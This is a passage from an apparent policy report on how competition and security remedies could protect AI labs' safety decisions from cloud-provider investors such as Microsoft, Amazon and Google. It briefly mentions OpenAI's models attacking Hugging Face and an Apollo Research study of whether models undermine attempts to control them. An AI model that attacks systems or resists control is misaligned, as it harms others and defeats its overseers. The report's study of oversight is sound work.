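A discount can have much the same effect as a ban on using other suppliers. If the lab gets 20% off everything once it buys 90% of its computing from the investor, it could lose the discount on the rest by moving a small part of its work elsewhere. The investor could also charge high fees for copying data out of its cloud. Comparing the lab's total bill with and without a second supplier would reveal both effects.

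A lab can also make itself dependent on a supplier through its own commitments. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is quoted in Anthropic's announcement of their deal as saying that Anthropic has committed to running its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for the next decade. Anthropic also uses Google's chips, so it has experience with more than one kind. A lab without that experience might be legally free to leave its supplier but have no software that works on another supplier's chips. An authority could require the lab to keep its main model running on at least two suppliers' chips and to test a switch once a year. This would bind the lab instead of the investor, and some of the lab's engineers would have to spend time on software that it might never need.

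Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. These would reduce its dependence on cloud providers more than any undertaking could, but they would take years to build, and Anthropic would have to earn or borrow the money in the meantime.

### Launching and withdrawing models

Strategic investors still get advantages in timing. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure", Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. OpenAI can still hold a model back from everyone. It is less clear whether OpenAI can first release a model to a small group on its own service, because the companies have not published a definition of "ship first". The phrase might mean only that a product has to run on Microsoft's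 computers, which ChatGPT could do, or that Microsoft's customers must get the product before anyone else's customers do.

Amazon announced an advantage of a different kind when it invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in 2024. For a limited period after each new model, only Amazon's cloud customers would be able to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, so a lab might want to offer it last. An undertaking against launch-parity clauses should cover such features as well as the model itself:

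> No agreement shall require the lab to offer a model, version or feature on the investor's cloud by the time it offers it anywhere else.

The investor could drop the clause and use financial incentives to get the same result, such as a lower marketplace fee for models that launch everywhere on the same day. An authority could detect this by checking whether any fee, credit or marketing payment depends on a launch date.

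A lab can include an investor's cloud service in a staged release. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, offered the lab's restricted model Claude Mythos on its Bedrock service only as a gated research preview, according to Newsquawk's *AWS (AMZN) announced the availability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI model*. Amazon had a commercial reason to accept tight limits on who could use the model, since the alternative may have been no access to it.

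A lab also has to be able to change its mind after a launch:

> The lab may delay, restrict or withdraw a model on the investor's cloud for safety reasons, without paying damages or losing any discount, credit or place in the queue for capacity.

An investor that wanted to keep selling the model could remove it slowly, citing technical problems. Server logs would record the hours between the lab's request and the model's last answer to a customer. The investor could also promise customers that the model would stay available for two years, so that the lab would hesitate to request a withdrawal that would break thousands of contracts. The order should require customer contracts to allow for a safety withdrawal from the start.

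Withdrawing a model can also do harm. A hospital that uses it to write up patients' notes would suddenly lose it and might have no replacement ready. The lab should be able to block a dangerous use without removing the whole model, and to give harmless users some warning when it can safely do so. If it withdraws a model from the investor's cloud but keeps it on its own service, it should have to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as weaker monitoring on the investor's cloud, but the lab might just want the customers for itself.

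### What Microsoft can do with OpenAI's models

A licence matters most when the investor disagrees with the lab about whether a model is safe to release. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to be very strong. The CMA noted that, under their 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. OpenAI gained rights to do so in 2021. The two companies have announced two major revisions to their agreements since the CMA closed its case.

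| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, not exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Licence until 2030, or until experts verify AGI if that is sooner | Not in the announcement |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but first on Azure |
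| Computing | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion from Azure; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

When OpenAI agreed to work with Amazon, between these two revisions, a joint statement published by Microsoft still described Microsoft's licence as exclusive. The later loss of exclusivity let OpenAI sell through Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft can still use everything the licence covers.

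Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as its Copilot assistants (Microsoft, 2025). It no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. Nadella said Microsoft planned to exploit its access to the models, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Keeps Royalty-Free OpenAI Access Through 2032 as Exclusivity Ends*. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft can also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to computing limits, which Microsoft (2025) described as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

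The public terms leave unclear whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI has held back. The October 2025 announcement counts models meant only for research or internal use as "research IP", to which Microsoft has rights until 2030 at the latest. It excludes model weights and architecture from research IP but gives Microsoft separate rights to them. The commentator Lockwood found the distinction unclear. On either reading, Microsoft had some rights to models that OpenAI was not selling. The companies have not published when OpenAI must hand over a model. The CMA found that OpenAI had to disclose certain things to Microsoft and that both could commercialise the technology, but it redacted the disclosure duties and many of the restrictions.

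The October terms also required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI. Neither company has said publicly what these guardrails are or who decides whether they are adequate, and the April announcement does not include them. So when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had the right to sell it. There is no sign that Microsoft tried to, and it would have risked its reputation by selling a model that the developer had publicly found unsafe.

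An undertaking could remove the doubt:

> The investor's licence to a model begins when the lab releases the model and is suspended while the lab has withdrawn it for safety reasons. Before release, the investor shall not use, release or share the model or anything derived from it.

The undertaking needs the words "anything derived from it" because an investor could otherwise train its own model on the unreleased model's answers and sell the copy under another name. Such copying would leave an unusual number of questions in the original's access logs, and the copy might repeat the original's odd mistakes. The undertaking would also need an exception for early testing by the investor's safety staff, limited to named people who cannot pass the model on. It could not stop Microsoft from developing an equally dangerous model with its own methods.

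### When the provider has good reason to refuse

A cloud provider must sometimes be able to cut off a customer quickly. If a model in an investor's data centre attacked another company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the investor should not have to give several months' notice before cutting off the lab's computing supply.

But a provider that can refuse service on safety grounds can also use safety as a pretext. Amazon's dispute with Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, shows how little protection an ordinary contract gives. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice that it would suspend its hosting over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, partly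 because the contract also allowed immediate suspension if a customer broke the acceptable use rules. Amazon may well have been right about the posts, but a lab with a similar contract would know that its supplier could suspend service before any dispute was settled.

A supply undertaking could include a narrow exception:

> The investor may suspend a workload immediately if the law requires it or the workload is causing serious harm. The investor must report the suspension within 24 hours, keep the chips reserved for the lab, and restore service when the cause ends.

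Keeping the chips reserved for the lab would remove most of what the investor could gain from a false alarm, because it could neither rent them to someone else nor use them for its own models. The exception also covers only the workload that causes the harm, so an investor that stopped all of a lab's training because of one bad test would have to explain why.

Disagreements that unfold more slowly are harder to handle. The provider's engineers might sincerely believe that the lab is about to train a model it can't control, even though the lab's safety body has approved the training. Under the undertaking, the provider would still have to supply the chips. This is a real drawback of the remedy, since the provider may be the only outsider that knows about the training and has the power to stop it. Because a competition authority would not be qualified to decide the question itself, a technical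 expert named in advance could hear the objection within a week, with supply continuing in the meantime unless the expert orders a pause.

The provider should have more freedom to refuse to sell the lab's model than to refuse to supply the lab with chips, because the lab can offer the model on another cloud and a company shouldn't have to sell a product it considers dangerous. But a refusal could hurt a lab that sells as much through cloud marketplaces as Anthropic does. The provider could be required to apply the same standard to its own models. If Google rejected a Claude model for failing a test that Gemini also failed, its stated reason would be hard to believe.

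### Microsoft and Activision

Competition authorities have disagreed about whether long-term promises of access are enough. The best-known recent example is Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, the maker of Call of Duty, announced in January 2022 for about $69 billion. The European Commission and the CMA both worried about cloud gaming, in which players stream games that run in a data centre. Microsoft had a strong position in that market and could have withheld Activision's games from rival services.

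Microsoft offered ten-year licences, which the European Commission accepted in May 2023. Consumers in the European Economic Area who had bought an Activision game could stream it on any cloud service, and the services got a free licence to provide it. An independent trustee would monitor compliance. The Commission thought the promises would leave consumers better off than before the merger, because Activision had not been licensing its games to streaming services.

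The CMA had rejected a similar offer three weeks earlier and blocked the deal. It thought the licences suited services where players stream games they have already bought, but did not properly cover others, such as subscriptions to a large collection of games. It also thought they made too little allowance for services that did not run on Windows. More generally, the CMA did not want to fix the terms of trade for ten years in a changing market and then have to supervise them.

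In August 2023 Microsoft proposed a different deal. Ubisoft, another games publisher, would buy the cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to Activision's existing games and any released over the next 15 years. Ubisoft could then license the games to any service, under any business model. The CMA cleared this version in October, with undertakings that let it enforce the sale to Ubisoft. Because Microsoft had given up control of the rights, the CMA no longer had to rely on Microsoft to treat its rivals fairly.

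The CMA's first objection applies strongly to computing supply. Chips change faster than games do, and the hardware listed in a schedule written in 2026 could be obsolete by 2030. But labs and cloud providers already sign ten-year contracts, so the authority would mostly be protecting terms that the companies had negotiated themselves. Supervision would also be easier than it would have been with many small streaming services, because the only beneficiary would be a large lab that knows when its chips are late.

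Microsoft's sale to Ubisoft also suggests which undertakings to replace with something more permanent. An investor can give up its rights to unreleased models through a single amendment to the licence, after which the authority only has to make sure the investor gets no new rights. Computing supply has no equally simple solution. The investor could sell the data centres that serve the lab to an independent operator, but if they use Google's or Amazon's own chips, the operator would still need Google or Amazon to repair and replace the chips.

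## Monitoring, enforcement and the record of past remedies

An undertaking on chip supply might have to last ten years. During that time, someone would have to detect and prove any breach by the investor, and act before it affected a model release.

### Who watches the investor

A monitoring trustee usually does the day-to-day work. In the UK, under the CMA's current guidance, *Merger remedies* (2025), the companies pay the trustee, but the CMA approves the choice and the fee, gives the instructions, and normally decides when the appointment ends. A trustee might be an accounting firm, a management consultancy or an industry expert. An accountant could check whether chips arrived on schedule, but would need help to tell whether a lab had dropped an important test.

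Companies also have to report on their own compliance, and they may leave things out. In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook, now Meta, £50.5 million for refusing to report fully on whether it was keeping Giphy separate while the CMA reviewed its purchase of the company. The gaps in Facebook's reports were easy to notice, but if an investor falsely reported that none of its executives had discussed a launch with the lab, the report would still look complete.

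Customers, competitors and whistleblowers can also complain, but the CMA warns that they may lack information or fear reprisals, as a lab waiting for chips might. The trustee could interview the lab's managers and safety staff every month so that nobody would have to complain.

Some remedies send disputes to arbitration. In EU cases, a customer typically tries to settle with the merged company first, with the trustee's help. If that fails, the customer has to show the tribunal a plausible case, which the company must then disprove. The tribunal can usually give a provisional ruling about a month after it starts work, and a final one within six months. This shift in the burden of proof would help a lab, which cannot see its investor's internal messages.

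### Fines, courts and expiry dates

The CMA can fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking an undertaking, and up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day of the breach. On Amazon's 2024 sales, the limits would be about $32 billion and $87 million a day. The FTC's daily penalties are far smaller. But the CMA has had this power only since January 2025, so the size of any fine it would impose is hard to predict.

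The CMA can also ask a court for an injunction, and anyone who suffers a loss because of a breach can sue the company responsible. For example, a hospital might sue an investor if criminals attacked it with a model that the investor had pressured the lab to release. The hospital would have to prove that the pressure caused the release and that the release caused the attack, which would be very difficult.

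Remedies also end. The CMA normally reviews one within ten years, and if circumstances have changed, it usually tries to remove the remedy instead of amending it. The CMA's *Strategic review of merger remedies 2025* (2025) proposed releasing 35 divestiture remedies more than ten years old. This makes sense for sales completed long ago, but in AI an investor could point to a large change in circumstances almost every year.

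A change of government can end a remedy much sooner. In January 2025, just before President Trump took office, the FTC finalised orders that kept the oil executives John Hess and Scott Sheffield off the boards of Chevron and ExxonMobil respectively. Ferguson, the agency's new chair, thought the legal theory behind the orders had no support in precedent, and the FTC set both aside that July. They had lasted about six months, although a board ban is one of the easiest remedies to monitor. White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) counts four consent decrees that US agencies modified or set aside between January 2025 and March 2026, all in oil and gas.

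### Months against days

*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) lists five recent lawsuits in which the FTC waited four and a half to ten months for a court's first ruling. In those cases the FTC was trying to stop mergers, and enforcing an existing order should be quicker. But a dispute about why a lab released a model would need much the same evidence, including internal messages, witnesses and experts.

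A lab can decide to release a model in a matter of days. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to assess some new models, when it used to allow months. An investor could threaten a lab's chip supply and see the model on sale within the same week.

A court can grant an urgent injunction against the investor within days. The order could stop the investor from withholding chips, but it would not recall a model the lab had already released. If the lab had published the model's weights, nobody could recall it.

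Enforcement would therefore have to work mainly by deterrence. In the invented example from the discussion of harm, releasing immediately was worth $180 million more to the investor than waiting. If the investor thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion to deter it. The CMA's maximum is high enough, but the FTC's penalty of about $20 million for a year-long violation is far too low.

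An authority could also collect some evidence before a model's release. Executives at the lab and the investor could sign a dated list of their contacts about the model, and the trustee could compare it with call records. Proving that a signed statement was false would be easier than proving that the investor had pressured the lab.

### What studies of past remedies found

Competition authorities have reviewed their past remedies several times to see whether they worked. The FTC (2017) examined 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012. It studied 50 in depth by interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data, used questionnaires for another 15, and reviewed 24 pharmaceutical orders separately. It rated about 83% of the 50 as successes or qualified successes.

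The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (2005) covered 96 remedies in 40 cases from 1996 to 2000, relying mostly on interviews. *Merger control*, a summary of the results, reports that 57% were effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective. The Commission overhauled its remedies policy after the study, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025).

The two success rates are not comparable, because the authorities defined success differently and each judged its own work. The FTC called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two to three years, and a qualified success if this took longer. By that standard, a remedy could count as a success even if an investor had steered a lab's releases for the first two years.

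Most of the remedies in both studies were sales of businesses or assets, so the results are weak evidence of how well promises of good conduct work. Sales can also fail. When the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged in 2015, the main buyer of the stores they had to sell went bankrupt within months, and Albertsons bought back 33 of the stores.

The evidence on behavioural remedies is thinner and mixed. The FTC's study covered only a few vertical mergers, which combine a supplier and a customer. The remedies in these mergers mostly regulated conduct, and the FTC counted them as successes. But the economist John Kwoka, who pooled published studies of past US mergers in a 2015 book, found that prices rose after most of the mergers and that remedies, especially behavioural ones, had often failed to prevent this.

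Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, argued that Kwoka's sample was small and came largely from a few industries, and that he had not given more weight to the more precise estimates. The sample-size objection is most serious for conduct remedies, because few of the mergers he studied had one. Kwoka's result is a reason for caution, but not a reliable estimate of how often remedies fail.

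In earlier work that the CMA cites, Kwoka and Diana Moss argued that such remedies might fail because it is often hard to specify fully what a company must do, which makes them hard to enforce. However, they accepted behavioural remedies in some vertical mergers, where the benefits are large and the remedy can separate them from the harm. A deal between a cloud provider and an AI lab is mostly vertical, so their work does not rule such remedies out.

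The UK's evaluations are case studies and do not give an overall success rate. The CMA's *Understanding past merger remedies* (2023) covers 23 cases, 14 of them from the Competition Commission. Outside consultants evaluated the latest five, which all involved selling part of a business that first had to be separated from the rest. The most relevant case for a lab is Centrica, from the Competition Commission's *Understanding past merger remedies* (2007). Centrica, a gas supplier, bought the UK's largest gas store and had to run it separately, behind a firewall. Ofgem, the energy regulator, already supervised the industry.

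All this research measured competition, using evidence such as prices, sales and whether a divested business survived. None of it measured whether managers made their decisions freely. If a lab kept its prices, customers and market share while its investor chose its release dates, the remedy would probably count as a success by these measures.

### Grail under Illumina

Illumina bought the cancer-test developer Grail in August 2021 without waiting for the European Commission's decision. That October, the Commission ordered it to keep Grail separate. Independent managers had to run Grail solely in Grail's interests. The companies could share confidential information only if the law or their ordinary business required it. Illumina had to fund Grail's operation and development and deal with Grail at arm's length.

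Like a lab, Grail depended on its investor for supplies as well as money, because it used Illumina's gene-sequencing machines. Illumina's duty to fund Grail also addressed the risk that the owner would cut the budget, which the Times undertakings had left open. Illumina kept paying even though Grail was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

No breach of the separation order became public. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the order was temporary and Illumina had good reason to comply while authorities in Europe and the US were deciding whether it could keep Grail. Grail's independence under the order had also depended on money that Illumina was forced to provide. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024, and within two months Grail announced it would cut about 30% of its jobs.

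Ten weeks after Illumina spun off Grail, the Court of Justice held, in a ruling on referrals, that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including a €432 million fine imposed almost two years after the purchase. If an authority's jurisdiction over a cloud-lab deal were equally doubtful, an investor could comply with an order for years before a court annulled it.

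### Openreach under BT

BT, formerly the state telephone monopoly, owns the network that many of its rivals use to reach British homes. In 2005 it gave undertakings to the regulator Ofcom to avoid a wider competition investigation. BT put the network into a division called Openreach, which had to offer rivals the same products, prices and service as BT's own retail business. A board with a majority of independent members checked whether it did so.

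By 2016 Ofcom had concluded that these undertakings were not enough. Rivals could check whether Openreach repaired their lines as quickly as BT's, but BT still controlled Openreach's budget, could influence its investments and had an incentive to favour its own business. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own staff and a mostly independent board. Openreach also had to consult its customers, including BT's rivals, about large investments, and could keep those talks confidential from BT.

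Outsiders can count and compare Openreach's repair times, as they could a lab's chip deliveries. Decisions about where to build a new network depend on judgment, which makes them closer to safety decisions. Ofcom was most concerned about decisions that depend on judgment, even though it had specialist staff and more than ten years' experience with the undertakings.

Legal separation would not give Anthropic any new independence from Google, because Anthropic is already a separate company with its own board. BT still owns Openreach and sets its overall budget, so the 2017 reform left Openreach financially dependent on BT in many ways.

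Ofcom's enforcement was slow as well. In March 2017 it fined BT £42 million because Openreach had underpaid other telecoms companies for late installations in 2013 and 2014. BT had broken rules separate from the undertakings, but the case shows how long a fine can take even when the regulator knows the industry well and the breach is about money.

### What authorities accept in 2026

*Beyond Divestitures* (Terra, Travers and Zhu, 2026) cites the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three as an example of the CMA's greater openness to behavioural remedies. In December 2024 the CMA accepted promises to invest in the network, cap some prices and offer set terms to smaller operators. This was the first time since 2020 that it had accepted a behavioural remedy after an in-depth investigation.

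The CMA also lists conditions that make such remedies less risky, including a short duration, a capable industry regulator, well-informed customers, terms that match normal business practice, and a stable industry. Vodafone and Three, for example, had Ofcom to monitor them. A cloud-lab deal would only partly meet these conditions. A lab knows when its chips are late, and long supply contracts are already normal, but the technology changes quickly and frontier AI has no regulator comparable to Ofcom.

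The CMA is more doubtful about guaranteed access when the product changes over time or capacity is limited, and both are true of AI chips. It also warns of "soft biases", such as giving one customer better support or earlier upgrades. In 2005 the Competition Commission rejected a promise of access in a proposed takeover of the London Stock Exchange, partly because of the risk of such biases. An investor could favour its own AI teams in the same ways and still meet every delivery date.

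In the US, Ferguson calls behavioural remedies "disfavored" because they are often difficult or impossible to enforce and make the FTC monitor individual companies. He has also criticised "fake settlements" that need extensive monitoring, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*. White & Case count 11 structural remedies, one behavioural and one mixed from the start of 2025 to March 2026. The FTC promised a full policy statement on remedies but had not published it when Thompson Hine's *Antitrust Monthly* (2026) reported on the agencies' approach in January 2026.

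The FTC can make exceptions for issues it cares about. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival IPG, the FTC accepted a ban on coordinating with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The concern was partly about media independence, although the FTC presented the case as one about competition. A remedy protecting a lab's safety independence would need a similar link to competition, and FTC leaders who considered that independence important.

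The European Commission still has the strongest preference for structural remedies. Terra and colleagues found that all 20 mergers it had cleared with remedies since the start of 2024 involved a structural remedy. According to JD Supra's *Back On Track*, the Commission has also expressed doubt about investment promises like those Vodafone and Three made. Its draft new merger guidelines did not address remedies directly, but Terra and colleagues thought the draft's change in approach might lead to more behavioural remedies. An investor that offered only a firewall and a supply promise would probably have its best chance of clearance in the UK, if the CMA had jurisdiction.

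### Who could judge whether a decision was free

Suppose a lab plans eight weeks of tests but stops after five and releases the model. The managers may have had enough results by then, or the investor's complaints may have made them impatient, and they may not know themselves which mattered more.

A lawyer with access to calendars and messages could find out whether the investor had applied pressure, but only an expert in AI testing could judge whether stopping after five weeks was reasonable. An authority could therefore appoint a trustee with technical evaluators on the team. The team could check whether the people who made the decision had the evidence they needed, whether the investor had contacted them, and whether the recorded reasons matched the test results. It would not have to prove what the managers were thinking.

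Labs have recently begun to let such evaluators in. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who work inside a lab with access comparable to an employee's, and who can follow decisions about how the lab builds and deploys its models and talk to staff directly. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

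Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also describes information about computing as commercially sensitive. A report that a chip supplier had pressed Anthropic over a release might contain such information, so an order would have to guarantee the authority access to the full version.

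OpenAI announced a more limited pilot in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the assessors publish independently, but that OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can explain these limits publicly.

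Altman had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he praised the choice of partners. An assessor who studies one set of tests for six weeks is unlikely to learn of an investor's call about a launch.

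Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A merger order could solve the problem of authority by requiring the lab to keep the evaluators and letting only the competition regulator remove them, and it could also guarantee their funding. It could do much less about social ties in a small field where most experts know each other.

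These evaluators look for dangerous models and weak safeguards, and none of the announced projects is about pressure from investors. They also work only inside the lab, but the clearest evidence of such pressure might be a message between two of the investor's executives about which customer should get the next chips. The trustee would therefore need access to the investor's files as well.

### Signs of a breach

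A monitor could look for the following signs, each of which might have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Evidence to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The lab moves a release date soon after contact with the investor | Call records, calendars, earlier launch plans | New test results arrived that week |
| The lab shortens a test or lowers its pass mark | The original test plan and later changes to it | The test was badly designed |
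| The final safety report is milder than the draft | Earlier drafts, comments and the names of editors | Staff corrected a mistake |
| The investor books advertising before the lab approves the launch | Marketing contracts and sales targets | The investor was planning for several possible dates |
| Supply talks stall just after a safety decision | Dated contract drafts and internal messages | Chips are scarce for everyone |
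| Safety staff stop proposing delays | Number of proposals each year, private interviews | The lab's models have become safer |

Coincidences are a serious problem for the first sign. Suppose executives from the two companies talk every ten working days. About one in five date changes would then fall within two working days after a call by chance. If the lab changed six release dates in a year, one or two matches would mean little. Four or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time and would justify a closer look. Even then, the monitor would have to allow for calls and date changes both becoming more frequent as a launch approaches.

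The last sign is the hardest to interpret, because managers who hold back out of fear leave nothing in the call records. The trustee could privately ask safety staff which delays they had considered and dropped, and why. The answers would be useful only if staff trusted the trustee not to identify them.

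## Other legal routes to the same protection

A trustee who reads an investor's files needs a legal order to work under, but that order can come from outside merger law. A government can attach conditions to an investment on national security grounds, or regulate dangerous models directly. A lab can also limit its investors' power in its own charter, which sets out who holds which votes.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Is safety a lawful aim? |
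|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger remedy | A competition authority | Jurisdiction and harm to competition | Investor and lab | Often about ten years | Only as part of competition |
| UK investment screening | A minister | A risk to national security from the deal | Investor, lab or both | Until a minister changes or ends it | Only where national security is at stake |
| US foreign-ownership agreement | A federal agency or committee | A foreign investor and a security risk | Foreign investor and company | Usually as long as the foreign stake | Only where national security is at stake |
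| The lab's charter | The lab and its shareholders | Nothing | Mainly the lab and its shareholders | Until they amend it | Yes |
| AI safety law | A legislature, then a regulator | A breach of a listed duty | The lab | Until repeal | Yes |

### Security conditions in the UK

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a British minister block an investment or attach conditions to it. A deal qualifies if the investor's shares or votes pass 25%, 50% or 75%, or if the investor gains material influence over the company's policy, a test borrowed from UK merger law. The Act has no turnover threshold, and it covers a foreign lab that sells to customers in the UK. The minister can act up to five years after the deal but must do so within six months of learning about it, whereas the CMA has four months. But the Act covers deals only as far back as November 2020, so it would not cover Microsoft's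 first investment in OpenAI either.

A British case involving Vodafone closely resembles a cloud provider's investment in an AI lab. The telecoms company e&, majority-owned by the United Arab Emirates government, had built up a stake of about 14.6% in Vodafone and signed an agreement that gave it a board seat. In January 2024 the British government decided that this amounted to material influence and required Vodafone to set up a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is the same size, but Amazon has no votes and no board seat.

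The Act applies to British investors as well as foreign ones. In July 2022 the government attached conditions when Epiris, a London investment firm, bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. The Act also covers intellectual property. That same month a minister stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A licence to a lab's models could therefore in principle come under review even if the licensee bought no shares.

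A safety condition would still need a link to national security. A minister could easily make that link for a model that helps attackers shut down a power grid, but not for one that gives bad medical advice. The minister would also have to show that the investment itself creates the risk. Amazon could argue that Anthropic would have built the same model with someone else's money.

If the minister made such an order, a court would probably not interfere. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order that made LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian billionaires, sell a British broadband business. This deference makes the power strong but leaves the decision to a politician, as the public-interest grounds in merger law do. The government usually publishes only a short summary of an order, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the order protected the lab's judgment or mainly gave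 officials early access to the models.

### How US agreements insulate a company from its owner

The most detailed rules for keeping an owner out of a company's decisions come from US defence contracting. Before a company can get access to classified information, it must address any "foreign ownership, control or influence" to the satisfaction of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. The arrangement required depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

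| Arrangement | Foreign investor's position | Who sits on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Small stake, no right to a director | Nobody from the investor |
| Security control agreement | Right to a director, but no effective control | The investor's director and at least one approved outsider |
| Special security agreement | Effective control | More approved outsiders than directors from the investor |
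| Proxy agreement | Effective control, with stricter separation | Approved proxy holders, and nobody from the investor |

Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to a small group of US citizens, usually at least three, who have security clearances and no earlier ties to the owner or the company. These proxy holders choose the chief executive and decide which contracts to take, while the owner keeps the profits. The company may still have to ask the owner before it sells most of its assets, merges, mortgages its property, dissolves or files for bankruptcy. The owner can normally remove a proxy holder only for something like gross negligence.

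A government security committee, made up of the proxy holders and executives with clearances, supervises contact with the owner. Employees must request meetings with the owner's representatives in advance and explain why, and the company records each visit. A security officer can approve routine meetings, while a proxy holder decides on more sensitive ones. Separate plans cover phone calls, emails and shared computer networks. The company must also list the services it gets from its owner, such as payroll or software, and explain how it controls the risks of each. It reports to the agency every year, and the agency inspects it.

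A special security agreement adapted for AI labs would require logging messages such as Nadella's text to Altman about charging for ChatGPT, and would make someone responsible for asking why the investor wanted to know. Companies have operated under these agreements for decades. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, runs its large US business under one, so close supervision does not have to stop a company from working on difficult technology.

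The Defense Department expects a company under a proxy agreement to be able to operate as a viable business independently of its owner, which would be a serious obstacle for a lab. A lab that gets most of its chips from one investor might not meet that standard, even if it kept good records of visits. The CMA had a similar concern about Sky News.

The evidence on enforcement is mixed. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of these contractors was sufficient. The department can withdraw a company's clearance, and the company would then lose its classified contracts. That threat is a strong deterrent for an arms maker but a much weaker one for a lab that earns most of its money from ordinary businesses.

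TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered a similar arrangement in 2022. A US subsidiary with an independent board would have guarded Americans' data, and the software company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's source code. US officials did not think they could monitor the arrangement. They pointed out that the code had about two billion lines, which Oracle had estimated would take it three years to review. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. A lab's trained model is even harder than source code to inspect for signs of an owner's influence.

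### Why these rules seldom reach a cloud provider

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake gives the investor a seat or observer on the board, access to important non-public technical information, or a part in major decisions about the technology. Congress wrote this list in 2018, before any cloud-lab deal, but it describes several of the ways a cloud provider can influence a lab.

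CFIUS has no power over an American investor in an American lab, so it could not restrict Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The Defense Department's rules apply only when the investor is foreign and the company wants a security clearance. The US could therefore use these powers to impose a visit log on SoftBank, the Japanese investor in OpenAI, but not to limit Microsoft's calls to Altman.

Congress could extend these rules to domestic investors in frontier labs. It would have to decide what the extended rules should protect, because the existing ones are designed to protect secrets and defence supplies. A proxy board could guard every secret and still release a dangerous model. British ministers could already use their Act against an American cloud provider, but the US government might object to their setting conditions on a deal between two American companies.

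### How Anthropic limits its investors

A lab can restrict an investor without government help if the investor accepts the terms. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 described five classes of shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how these classes separate financial rights from voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
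|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
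| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google therefore have no say in who sits on the board, and buying more Class N shares would not give them votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and the buyer can vote. However, the buyer would only be joining the minority while the founders' share exists.

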